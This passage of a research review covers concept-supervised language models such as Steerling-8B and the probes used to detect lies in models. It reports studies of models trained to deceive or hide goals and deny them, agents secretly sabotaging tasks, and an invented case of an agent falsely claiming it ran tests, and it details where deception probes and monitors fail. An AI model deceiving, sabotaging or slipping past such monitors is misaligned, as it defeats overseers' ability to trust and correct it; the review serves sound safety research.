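| Text (number of concepts) | Concept accuracy, with adversary | Concept accuracy, without | Steering success, with adversary | Steering success, without |
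|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2) | 96.4% | 96.8% | 82% | 57% |
| Yelp reviews (2) | 98.6% | 98.3% | 95% | 69% |
| News (4) | 94.4% | 94.2% | 85% | 52% |
| Encyclopedia entries (14) | 99.2% | 99.3% | 76% | 21% |

The concepts were equally easy to read with and without the adversary, and about as easy as in a Llama 3 model fine-tuned to classify them directly. The adversary changed only how the units affected the output. Without it, steering was far less reliable, though it still beat chance on the last two collections, where random text would match 25% and 7% of the time.

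The adversary removes only information that a linear classifier can find, so a nonlinear probe might still recover the concept. The final layer is also linear, so the removed information is what it could use most directly. Some generated text was also less fluent. Generated Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 13.0 under a separate language model, compared with 6.6 for reviews from an ordinary fine-tuned model. Sun and colleagues consider such differences minor because disfluent text can have a perplexity of about 500.

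Their text classifiers, which use hundreds of concepts, have a labelling problem similar to the one in the bird data. The researchers used a sentence-comparison model to score how well each concept matched each text, then set the score to zero if the concept belonged to a different class from the text. This correction raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points on average. It also means that any nonzero concept label reveals the class, so a unit can fit its labels partly by first detecting the class.

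### A concept library written by language models

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes concept supervision on a far larger scale, in Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts. The researchers work at Guide Labs, which built the model, and they designed the metrics they used to judge it, so outside tests are especially valuable.

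No suitable concept library existed, so the researchers built one with a pipeline called Atlas. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks, and a language model wrote free-form tags for each chunk, producing about 14 million distinct tags. They grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. They then trained a smaller model to assign the resulting concepts and used it to label about 11 billion chunks, totaling 1.5 trillion tokens.

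Nearly all the concepts are topics, but the library also includes about 80 labels for tone and 8 for categories relevant to AI alignment. The labels describe the text, so a "deception" label would mark a passage about lying, whether or not the model was lying.

The smaller model's final labels are noisier than the original tags used to build the library. A language model rated the relevance of both from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the concept was at least minimally present. The original tags averaged 3.62, and the final labels averaged 2.94. Human raters scored matched samples from the earlier stages about 0.4 points higher than the language model did.

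Madsen and colleagues also asked people whether the concepts made sense. For each concept, they listed the words with the highest "lift", meaning words that are much more common in chunks with that label than in text generally. Nine people saw the lists for 100 concepts without the concepts' names. They judged the list to show a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, a borderline one in 27%, and to be incoherent in 17%.

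Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the word lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Atlas names averaged 3.98, names written by other participants 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts 2.72 or less. This is good evidence that the language model named the word lists sensibly. But the study tested only the library, so it can't show that a unit inside Steerling-8B responds to the concept it is named after.

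### Known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens. It works through a text in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in the tokens within each block in any order. Its concept module sits just before the last layer. At each position, one small network uses the hidden vector h to compute an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1 for each named, or "known", concept. Another computes an activation uⱼ for each of about 101,000 "unknown" concepts, which have no labels. Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B*, calls these "discovered" concepts.

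Every concept has its own learned vector, Kᵢ or Uⱼ. The module multiplies each vector by its activation and adds up the results:

k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ and û = Σ uⱼUⱼ

Whatever these sums miss goes into a residual, ε = h − k̂ − û. The last layer receives h̄ = k̂ + û + ε and compares it with a vector W_y for each token y, so the token's score (its logit) is

k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Madsen and colleagues emphasise that this decomposition is exact. But it is exact by definition, since substituting the formula for ε gives h̄ = h. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) sets out the same two steps in a diagram of the model: subtract the concept information to get the residual, then add it back. In the finished model, the module therefore has no effect on the output unless someone edits it. The sum would also be exact if the concept vectors were random, as in this invented example for a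 token with a score of 5:

| Concept vectors | Known part | Unknown part | Residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Random | −1.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

A researcher could decompose an ordinary model's scores just as exactly by using directions found with probes and treating whatever is left over as a residual. Any advantage of Steerling's module must come from training, which may make each vector represent the concept it is named after and keep the residual small.

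The decomposition makes the direct effect of an edit predictable. Lowering one activation from 0.9 to 0 while keeping the residual fixed changes the score of token y by exactly −0.9 × Kᵢ·W_y. If the model recomputed the residual after the edit, the change would cancel out.

### The training losses

Training adds three losses to the usual loss for predicting tokens. The concept loss has to deal with labels that apply to a whole chunk and don't say which token expresses the concept. Madsen and colleagues combine the activations kₜ for one concept across the masked tokens of a chunk:

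chunk probability = 1 − Π(1 − kₜ)

For activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 0.86. The loss is the cross-entropy between this probability and the chunk's label. If the chunk is labeled as containing the concept, one strong activation can make the loss low, but so can many weak ones. A hundred tokens with activations of 0.01 give a chunk probability of 0.63, even though no single token shows the concept clearly.

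The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part û to match what is left of h after subtracting the vectors of the concepts labelled as present. This pushes the residual towards zero. The independence loss penalises covariance between the known part k̂ and the unknown part û, to keep û from duplicating the named concepts.

Two further measures encouraged the model to use its concepts. Dropout randomly removed residual information during training, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later. Madsen and colleagues also replaced the predicted known concepts with the labelled ones, partly to limit leakage. They did this at every step at first, half the time by the end of pretraining, and not at all by the end of mid-training, a shorter second stage. By then, the token loss acted on the model's own concept predictions, as in the joint training that causes leakage in CBMs.

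### Four metrics and their blind spots

Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the module, using amounts of compute that spanned three orders of magnitude. They did this for diffusion models and for ordinary autoregressive models, which predict one token after another. In the models with the module, they tracked four metrics:

- Concept loss is the loss described above, measured on new text.
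- Concept independence loss is the covariance penalty, also measured on new text.
- Concept contribution is the share of a token's score that comes from the known and unknown parts together, ignoring plus and minus signs.
- Known concept alignment is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens that a concept's vector most promotes match the concept's name.

All four metrics improved with compute in both kinds of model. Compute alone explained between 49% and 75% of the variation in each metric. Increasing model size mainly improved the two losses, adding training text mainly improved alignment, and both improved contribution. The researchers used the small diffusion models to predict the metrics of Steerling-8B after mid-training.

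| Metric | Predicted | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 1.91 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

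The concept loss looks tiny because almost every concept is absent from almost every chunk. In Madsen and colleagues' tests, the labelling model assigned about eight concepts per chunk, or 0.024% of the library. A detector that gave every concept a probability of 0.024%, regardless of the text, would have a loss of about 0.0023, which also rounds to 0.002. The loss fell with compute, so the units may well detect their concepts, but the published figure doesn't show how well. An AUROC or F1 score for each concept would be much more informative.

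Concept contribution is also hard to interpret because it counts unknown concepts as concepts. After mid-training, the residual made up about 12% of the total on this measure, but the main text doesn't split the other 88% between known and unknown concepts. A model that sent everything through the unknown part would score 100%. Parts that cancel out can also inflate the metric. If the known part adds 10 to a token's score, the unknown part subtracts 9 and the residual adds 1, the total is 2. Half of that comes from the residual, yet the concept contribution is 19/20, or 95%.

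Like whitening, the independence loss deals only with linear relations, so the two parts can still share information. The loss also depends on the scale of the vectors, which complicates comparisons between models. Doubling every entry of the unknown part would quadruple the loss without changing how much information the two parts share.

More training didn't always improve the metrics within a single run. In the last third of pretraining, the independence loss rose sharply, to a peak of about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues attribute this partly to the model increasingly using its own concept predictions instead of the labels. Mid-training brought the loss down, helped by an extra penalty on covariance between the residual and the known part, but instruction tuning raised it again.

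None of this shows whether the module causes the improvement with scale. Larger language models generally represent text better, so concepts might also be easier to find in larger models without the module.

### The cost in performance

The module makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, which have 10 million parameters outside it, but only 4% of Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues describe the penalty for adding it as a small offset that doesn't grow with scale. In their fits, each tenfold increase in compute lowered the best achievable loss by about 13% in ordinary autoregressive models and 15% in those with the module. For diffusion models, the reductions were 11% without the module and 15% with it.

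The gap therefore shrank over the tested range, though Madsen and colleagues think this is partly because the large module held back the smallest models. The fits are a poor guide beyond that range. They imply that with unlimited compute, adding the module would lower an autoregressive model's loss from 1.86 to 1.19, a huge improvement. The results better support the conclusion that the penalty didn't grow in the models the team trained.

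After pretraining on 1.2 trillion tokens and mid-training on another 150 billion, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%. Steerling's score is about 10% below that mean in relative terms. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five comparable models averaged 45.4%.

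These comparisons can't isolate the module's effect because the models also differ in their training data and methods. Isolating it would require an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the module. Madsen and colleagues did compare versions with and without the residual. Removing the residual automatically raises concept contribution to 1, but they kept it because performance suffered too much without it.

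### Training the model to respond to steering

To steer Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues add a concept's vector to the hidden vectors in several layers before the module. They expected this to work after pretraining, since the model already used these vectors. But about a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones, never activated however strongly the researchers steered.

They therefore added four short steering phases near the start of mid-training, each a single pass through 400 million individually labeled tokens. In these phases they injected a concept's vector wherever the text expressed that concept, and added two new losses. The first trains the concept's unit to activate, and the second trains the model to give more probability to the words with the highest lift for the concept. Like interchange intervention training, this trains a concept's effect on the output as well as the value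 of its unit.

A language model gave the resulting text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how clearly it expressed the target concept and one for fluency. The last column is their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. The scores are averages over 72 random concepts.

| Method | Concept | Fluency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
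| Steering after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but less fluently, and its combined score only matched that of prompting the pretrained model. The steering phases seem to have helped mainly with fluency. In a shorter comparison, adding them to mid-training raised the concept score from 1.21 to 1.24 and fluency from 0.99 to 1.14. Benchmark performance barely changed.

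The second steering loss also affects how to read the alignment metric, because the steering phases explicitly trained the model to connect each concept with its typical words. Madsen and colleagues present alignment as something no loss trained directly, but this was true only in pretraining.

### What the metrics leave untested

Madsen and colleagues' metrics mainly address two of the five questions about a concept unit, namely whether the concept can be read out and whether the output depends on it. They are much less informative about whether each concept has a separate direction, whether its unit carries other information, and whether it responds to the right evidence.

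Madsen and colleagues argue that giving each named concept its own vector avoids superposition, the packing of more directions into a space than it has dimensions. But the known part of the module stores two vectors for every concept, each with as many dimensions as h, so its share of the parameters implies that h has at most about 5,000 dimensions. At most about 5,000 of the 33,732 vectors could therefore be mutually perpendicular. Random vectors barely overlap in a space that large, so unrelated concepts may interfere little with each other. Related concepts could overlap a lot, and none of the metrics compares one named concept with another.

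Leakage is also largely unmeasured. Madsen and colleagues describe the risk, giving the example of a "sports" unit that also encodes gender. Their independence loss compares the known part as a whole with the unknown part, so it can't detect this kind of leakage. Their main text reports no leakage score for individual units.

It also does not report a test of whether a unit responds to the right evidence. A label covers a whole chunk, so if passages about tax law are usually formal, a "tax law" unit could learn to detect formality. Testing the unit on informal passages about tax law, or formal passages about something else, would reveal this. In one encouraging example from Sun and colleagues' own model, a sentiment unit stays neutral at "zero" in a review and becomes strongly positive at "zero complaints".

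### Outside tests

Barbiero and colleagues examined how many named concepts influence Steerling's predictions. They calculated how small changes in the input change the vector sent to the last layer, then checked how much of this change the most active named concepts alone could account for. About 500 concepts, or 1.5% of the library, accounted for nearly all of it. They conclude that the model's predictions depend on supervised concepts.

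The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds because the calculation left out the unknown concepts. It suggests that a small share of the named concepts accounts for most of the named concepts' contribution to the prediction, but not how much of the full prediction depends on them. Keeping only 16 concepts made the model's predictions worse. The test is also not entirely independent, as Guide Labs thanks Barbiero for feedback on its paper.

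In *Interpretability without actionability*, which appeared several months before Madsen and colleagues' paper, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether editing concepts could correct medical mistakes. They gave Steerling-8B 400 patient cases, 144 of which needed urgent attention. The model flagged 35% of the urgent cases and 30% of the others, barely better than guessing.

The researchers then edited the 20 concepts most associated with each type of emergency. On the physician-written cases, their best setting, zero, corrected 17 of 85 missed emergencies but spoiled 25 of 47 correct answers. Setting 20 random concepts to zero corrected 26 and spoiled 29. Basu and colleagues conclude that steering did no better than random interference, and suggest that the concepts contribute almost nothing, since 99.92% of activations were below 0.01.

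But that last figure is about what a working model should produce, because it leaves 27 of the 33,732 concepts above 0.01 and most short texts involve only a few topics. It also casts doubt on the steering result. Setting random concepts to zero should do very little if nearly all of them are already close to zero, yet it changed 55 of 132 answers. Many of these changes may be due to chance, because the model sampled its original answers at random from its predictions. Running the model again without edits would have shown how many answers change anyway. The experiment doesn't support the idea that editing concepts corrects mistakes, but it isn't strong evidence against it either.

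Basu and colleagues also fitted linear probes to Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. The probes distinguished urgent from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, although the model's own answers flagged only 45% of the urgent ones. Some of that success may come from how the researchers assembled the cases. Physicians wrote 92% of the urgent cases but only 27% of the harmless ones, and the rest were real patient messages. A probe that detected only whether a physician wrote the case would have an AUROC of 0.83.

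Qwen and Steerling differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show whether the concept module makes concepts easier to find. Madsen and colleagues could test this because they trained small models with and without the module on the same text, but in their main text they don't compare the two kinds of model using the same probes.

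## What honesty labels teach a probe

People who label birds may disagree about whether a belly is red, but they agree on what to look at. Honesty is less settled. The examples that researchers use to train honesty and deception probes have labels for at least five different properties: whether a statement is true, whether the model represents it as true, whether someone told the model to deceive, whether the text is about lying, and whether the answer is the one the task calls for. These invented cases separate them:

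| Case | True | Represented as true | Told to deceive | Text about lying | Answer the task calls for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misinformed model names Sydney as Australia's capital | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Told to lie about France's capital, a model says Lyon | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Told the same, it says Paris | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A model accurately summarises a fraud trial | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
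| An agent that skipped its tests reports that it ran them | no | no | no | no | no |

Only the second column distinguishes the honest mistake in the first row from the lie in the last. But if a training set contains only ordinary honest answers and lies like the one about Lyon, the first four columns divide the examples the same way, and a probe could learn any of the four.

### Labelling a model's own state

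A label in the second column describes the network itself, unlike a label for wing colour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) shows how uncertain such labels can be. In one example, the prompt casts Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. The model says all the documents are secure, which a standard honesty benchmark would count as a lie. But it also describes its own rigid posture and unwavering eyes, as if it were writing fiction.

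A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Its statement "I am Qwen" may therefore have been sincere. And a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned a reflex, without any belief about the right answer. Labelling known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent makes examples easier to collect, but it doesn't solve any of these three problems.

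Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that proving a model believes the opposite of what it says is partly circular, because a researcher must first detect the belief, which is the lie detector's job. They trained 13 models with hidden behaviours and kept only the lies where the model's written reasoning showed the belief. One type of model treats the user as female but denies knowing the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues checked this belief on new tasks, such as translations into French where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The better of their two base models showed the intended behaviour in 78% of cases.

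Detectors that worked on prompted lies did badly on these models. For two probes and a classifier based on answer probabilities, median balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on honest answers) fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to select the lies.

### Truth and the model's own judgement

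In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) separated the first two columns using maths and film questions. Lu had four language models answer each question several times, then asked each model whether it believed a given answer was correct. The useful cases are correct answers that the model rejects and wrong answers that it endorses. A probe for truth should rank the rejected correct answers above the endorsed wrong ones, and a probe for the model's judgement should do the reverse.

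Lu computed a direction by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for correct ones, using only the answer key as labels. Lu fitted the direction on one subject and tested it on the other. In all eight comparisons, it tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above correct answers the model rejected, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. Although the labels marked correctness, the probe learned something closer to the model's judgement, which usually agrees with the answer key.

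This error is useful for detecting lies, since a lie contradicts the model's judgement and not necessarily the facts. But a model may endorse an answer because it sounds familiar. The test also covered only confident judgements, on questions the models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong.

### Labels taken from instructions

Many deception probes have labels for the third column. Researchers usually put the same sentence, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal", after an instruction to act as an honest person and after an instruction to act as a deceptive one. The probe learns to tell which instruction came before the sentence. It reads activations from before the sentence ends, so it can't rely on whether the sentence is true.

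*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tests 2,000 such probes. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, and the choice of facts 2.5%. With the default instructions, a probe scored an AUROC of 0.374 on lies told under pressure about facts the model knew. It also flagged harmless fiction as deceptive. When a prompt cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, the probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX. The researchers suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie, which would put it closer to the fifth column than the second.

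In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu works out how often "told to deceive" and "is lying" agree. If each question appears once with each instruction, and the deceptive instruction always calls for a lie, the agreement is

½ × [(1 − lying rate when told to be honest) + lying rate when told to deceive]

Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, lied 11.8% of the time under one instruction to be honest and 68.8% of the time under the matching instruction to be deceptive. The label for which instruction it received and the label for whether it lied therefore agreed on 78.5% of its answers. If the model always obeyed, the two labels would agree on every answer, and no amount of this data could distinguish them. If researchers insert the same true sentence after both instructions, the training data contain no false statements.

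### Telling a secret to an ally and a rival

Jayabahu's main experiment isolates the fifth column. A prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The task is to give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. The model answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change at random between trials.

| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
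| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

If a researcher fits a probe for the true bit on ally trials only, the labels are identical to those for the prescribed answer, so a probe for either one would be the same. More ally trials wouldn't help distinguish the two, just as more examples wouldn't help distinguish black wings from water if black-winged birds appear only over water.

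On rival trials, the two names lead to opposite scores. Let s₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial where the true bit is 1, and s₀ its score on one where the bit is 0. As a truth probe, its AUROC is the probability that s₁ is greater than s₀. But the prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the true bit is 0. As a probe for the prescribed answer, its AUROC is therefore the probability that s₀ is greater than s₁. One score must be higher unless they tie, and a tie adds half to each side, so

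AUROC for truth + AUROC for prescribed answer = 1

For example, suppose the scores are 0.2 and 0.6 when the bit is 1, and 0.5 and 0.9 when it is 0. The trial with bit 1 scores higher in only one of the four pairs (0.6 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer. Someone who calculated only the first number might conclude that the network had lost or hidden the truth, when the probe may be detecting something else.

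Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B, another small open model, until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the last layer, the probe fitted only on ally trials averaged an AUROC for truth of 0.006 across three training runs. On the same held-out activations, a probe fitted on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 in all three runs.

The gap between these numbers exaggerates how much the second probe recovered, because reversing the first probe's scores would give 0.994 on rival trials. The second probe's advantage is that its labels require one rule for both kinds of user, which neither the prescribed answer nor its reverse provides. But Jayabahu didn't save the second probe's AUROC on held-out ally trials, so the experiment doesn't establish how well the probe works for both kinds of user.

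A probe fitted on ally trials won't always follow the prescribed answer either. In another experiment, the researcher fitted two probes on Llama-3.1-8B using different system prompts. Both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but their AUROCs for truth on the same rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986. Testing on more ally trials would not have revealed this difference.

Jayabahu acknowledges several limits to the experiment. The prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of it rather than something the model worked out. In a harder task, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial again reached 1.000 in a version of Gemma instructed to lie, but only in later layers, and none of the models tested on the harder task deceived reliably. In the main comparison, the second probe was trained on about 700 examples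 and the first on about 350, so the gain can't be attributed to the labels alone. Someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may also have no labelled rival trials.

A perfect readout also doesn't mean that the model uses the direction. Pushing the reward-trained Gemma's activations along the second probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In an instructed model, pushing along the first probe's direction changed the answers much more than pushing along the second's, even though the second probe gave the better readout.

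### Eight published probes on role-play

The secret-bit game is artificial, but a similar confusion appears in published probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models. Half came from the ordinary assistant and half from the same models playing one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently says.

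The character's prompt gives away the label in this data, because every false answer follows one. The researchers therefore also placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt. Three further tests reversed the usual relation between truth and something else:

- *Likelihood*: the prompt included wrong answers to other questions and a scoring rule that rewarded them, which made the next wrong answer more likely than the right one.
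- *Persona belief*: the prompt gave the model a character who privately believed something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- *Compliance*: the prompt asked for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, so that "[11]" followed the instruction and "(13)" was correct.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. It has nine rows for the eight published probes because the researchers tested one of them in two forms.

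| What the probe's training examples contrast | Original prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
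| Characters with a motive to be honest or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Accurate and false replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
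| The researchers' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last column resembles the result with the secret bit. Eight of the nine published versions ranked the wrong but compliant answers as more truthful. The ninth passed, but it had an AUROC of 0 on persona belief, so it was hardly better at detecting truth.

Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on simple facts, some of them preceded by an instruction to answer falsely. They labelled both possible answers by whether they were true, which separated truth from compliance. The probe's perfect score on the compliance test is therefore unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on characters is more informative, because its training data included no such characters. The closest published probe was trained on two of the same three topics but without conflicting instructions, and scored 0.885.

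A probe can score low under a character prompt without being wrong. If the model has adopted a flat-earther's beliefs, a probe could correctly detect that "the Earth is flat" matches them, and the researchers' definition would count this as a failure. That definition suits someone who wants to catch false information whatever its cause. Other confounders remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored 0.171 with the same character prompt.

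### FIBS and unstated deception

Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results when they trained probes on FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a collection of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Each label records whether the model's last reply contains a known falsehood. The transcript or common knowledge is nearly always enough to determine this, so the same label works for many models.

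About three-quarters of the transcripts take an existing conversation and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The first answer and the reply to this question can each be honest or deceptive, which gives four combinations. The label describes the reply, so a speaker who lied and then admits it is labeled "honest", and one who told the truth and then denies it is labeled "deceptive". Neither an earlier lie nor the word "yes" is therefore enough to predict the label. The researchers also balanced the two labels and controlled for length.

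They applied a similar idea when using the probes. They wrote "Yes" as the model's reply to a follow-up question, then wrote "No" instead, scored each reply, and took the difference. If the earlier conversation shifts both scores equally, for example because it is about lying, that shift cancels out.

The probes first had to detect sabotage by agents doing ordinary computer tasks. Some agents were also told to do a hidden side task. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, two collections of such tasks. The best language models that monitored only the agents' actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. On the largest Qwen model, at a 1% false-alarm rate, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model.

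The saboteurs were following instructions, so the third column could account for part of this. The harmless steps came from honest agents and from saboteurs who hadn't yet begun their side task. A probe that detected only the instruction would perfectly separate sabotage from the honest agents' steps, but its AUROC against the saboteurs' earlier steps would be 0.5. If honest agents produced 90% of the harmless steps, the overall AUROC would still be 0.95. In one plotted episode, the probe's score crosses the alarm threshold just as the side task begins, which suggests that the probe detects more than the instruction. Separate AUROCs for the two groups of harmless steps would show how general this is.

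Unstated deception is a better test of whether a probe reads something about the model itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues used seven of Cooney and colleagues' models with hidden behaviours and an eighth they trained themselves. They asked each model about its own hidden goal and about goals it didn't have, then removed the written reasoning from its denials. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two trained to assume the user's gender, and 0.63 for one trained to do badly at maths. That lowest score rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model's hidden behaviour, perhaps because the model didn't otherwise represent itself as having the goal.

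Asking a model whether it had responded truthfully worked about as well as probing it. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared how likely each model was to answer "No" and "Yes" to this question. The resulting score had a median AUROC of 0.913, while their most flexible probe had 0.908. They had also kept only lies that were visible in the model's reasoning before removing that reasoning, so they may have left out the hardest cases.

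Their eighth model steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs and denies doing so, but behaves normally with free users. The probe had an AUROC of 0.997 on the denials to business customers, but on the same denials to free users its AUROC was 0.75 and it caught only 2%. The researchers suggest that the persona for free users may not "believe" it has the goal. If so, these denials aren't lies, and the labels are wrong rather than the probe.

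### How much label design explains

The probes in the role-play test and those trained on FIBS differ in more than their labels. FIBS is larger and more varied, some of its probes read many layers and tokens at once, and the tests are different. Label design best explains the scores far below 0.5, since a probe that lacked information would score near 0.5. More training data alone doesn't prevent the problem. The published probe with the worst compliance score was trained on 129,776 replies, more than any of the others. In its training data, a false reply always contradicted the prompt, so the same label marked both truth and agreement with the prompt.

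The amount of training data mattered as well as the labels. With the mix of sources in FIBS held fixed, performance on SHADE-Arena kept improving as the training set grew to its full size. The probe's capacity mattered less. On the larger models, a simple average of linear probes was usually within 0.05 of the most complex design, though on Kimi K3 it scored 0.89 and the complex probes scored 0.98.

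More varied training data can also help without a more complex probe. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on ordinary true and false statements. These probes scored only about 0.55 on answers that a model had changed to please the user, and on a test where the user expected false statements, so true ones counted as lies. A linear probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on every kind. The model therefore already contained a suitable direction that training on the narrower labels hadn't found.

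A fair test of label design would train the same type of probe on two equally large and varied samples that differ only in whether truth and compliance can vary independently, then run both probes on role-play and sabotage. Even if the probe trained with the better labels did clearly better, that wouldn't settle what counts as a model's belief when it plays a character.

### From a probe to an honesty unit

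None of the networks probed in these studies had an honesty unit, but Jayabahu's argument would apply to one too, because it depends only on the labels. If engineers trained a unit to predict the true bit using ally trials alone, the concept loss would be the same as for a unit trained to predict the prescribed answer. The unit could have perfect concept accuracy on ally trials and still be wrong on every rival trial. Its training data, as well as its tests, would therefore need to include cases where the possible labels disagree.

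The role-play tests would carry over too, since they need only a score for each answer, but the published AUROCs would not, because concept supervision changes the features, which a probe can only read. A trained unit might separate truth from compliance better, or merge the two if the labels never distinguish them. Labels for the second column have a further weakness, because training on honesty may change the beliefs they describe.

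A wrong label could also do more damage in a unit than in a probe. A probe that confuses honesty with compliance gives a false reading but doesn't change the model's answers. If the model's output depends on a unit that confuses the two, turning up the "honesty" unit could make the model more obedient, including when it is told to lie.

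## How training on honesty changes what probes can find

Fitting a probe doesn't change a language model, but training the model to be honest does, and this may strengthen, move or weaken the signals that probes detect. Developers can train a model on honest or dishonest answers, which supervises only its text. They can also train it on a probe's score, adjusting the model until the probe classifies its activations as honest. Or they could give it a unit that is trained on honesty labels and that its answers depend on. Only this third method would supervise a concept the way a concept bottleneck model (CBM) does. Nobody appears to have published a language model with such a unit, so most of the evidence comes from the other two methods.

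### Fine-tuning on wrong answers

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained two versions of each of five language models. One was trained on correct answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the other on plausible wrong answers. Both versions kept the original weights and learned a small set of extra ones, called a LoRA adapter. Zolfaghari then tested whether a linear probe could distinguish the activations of the "honest" version from those of the "dishonest" one. Zolfaghari calls the trained behaviour "synthetic dishonesty" because the experiment doesn't show that the "dishonest" version knows the right answers.

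The table gives the AUROCs. For the MMLU column, Zolfaghari fitted the probe on TruthfulQA and tested it on seven subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The last two columns come from further checks, described below. The figures for Gemma-2-2B are averages over three runs.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | MMLU | Unrelated fine-tuning | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
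| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.805 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.819 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.994 | 0.552 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.838 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.529 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.730 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.560 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.913 | 1.000 | 0.553 |

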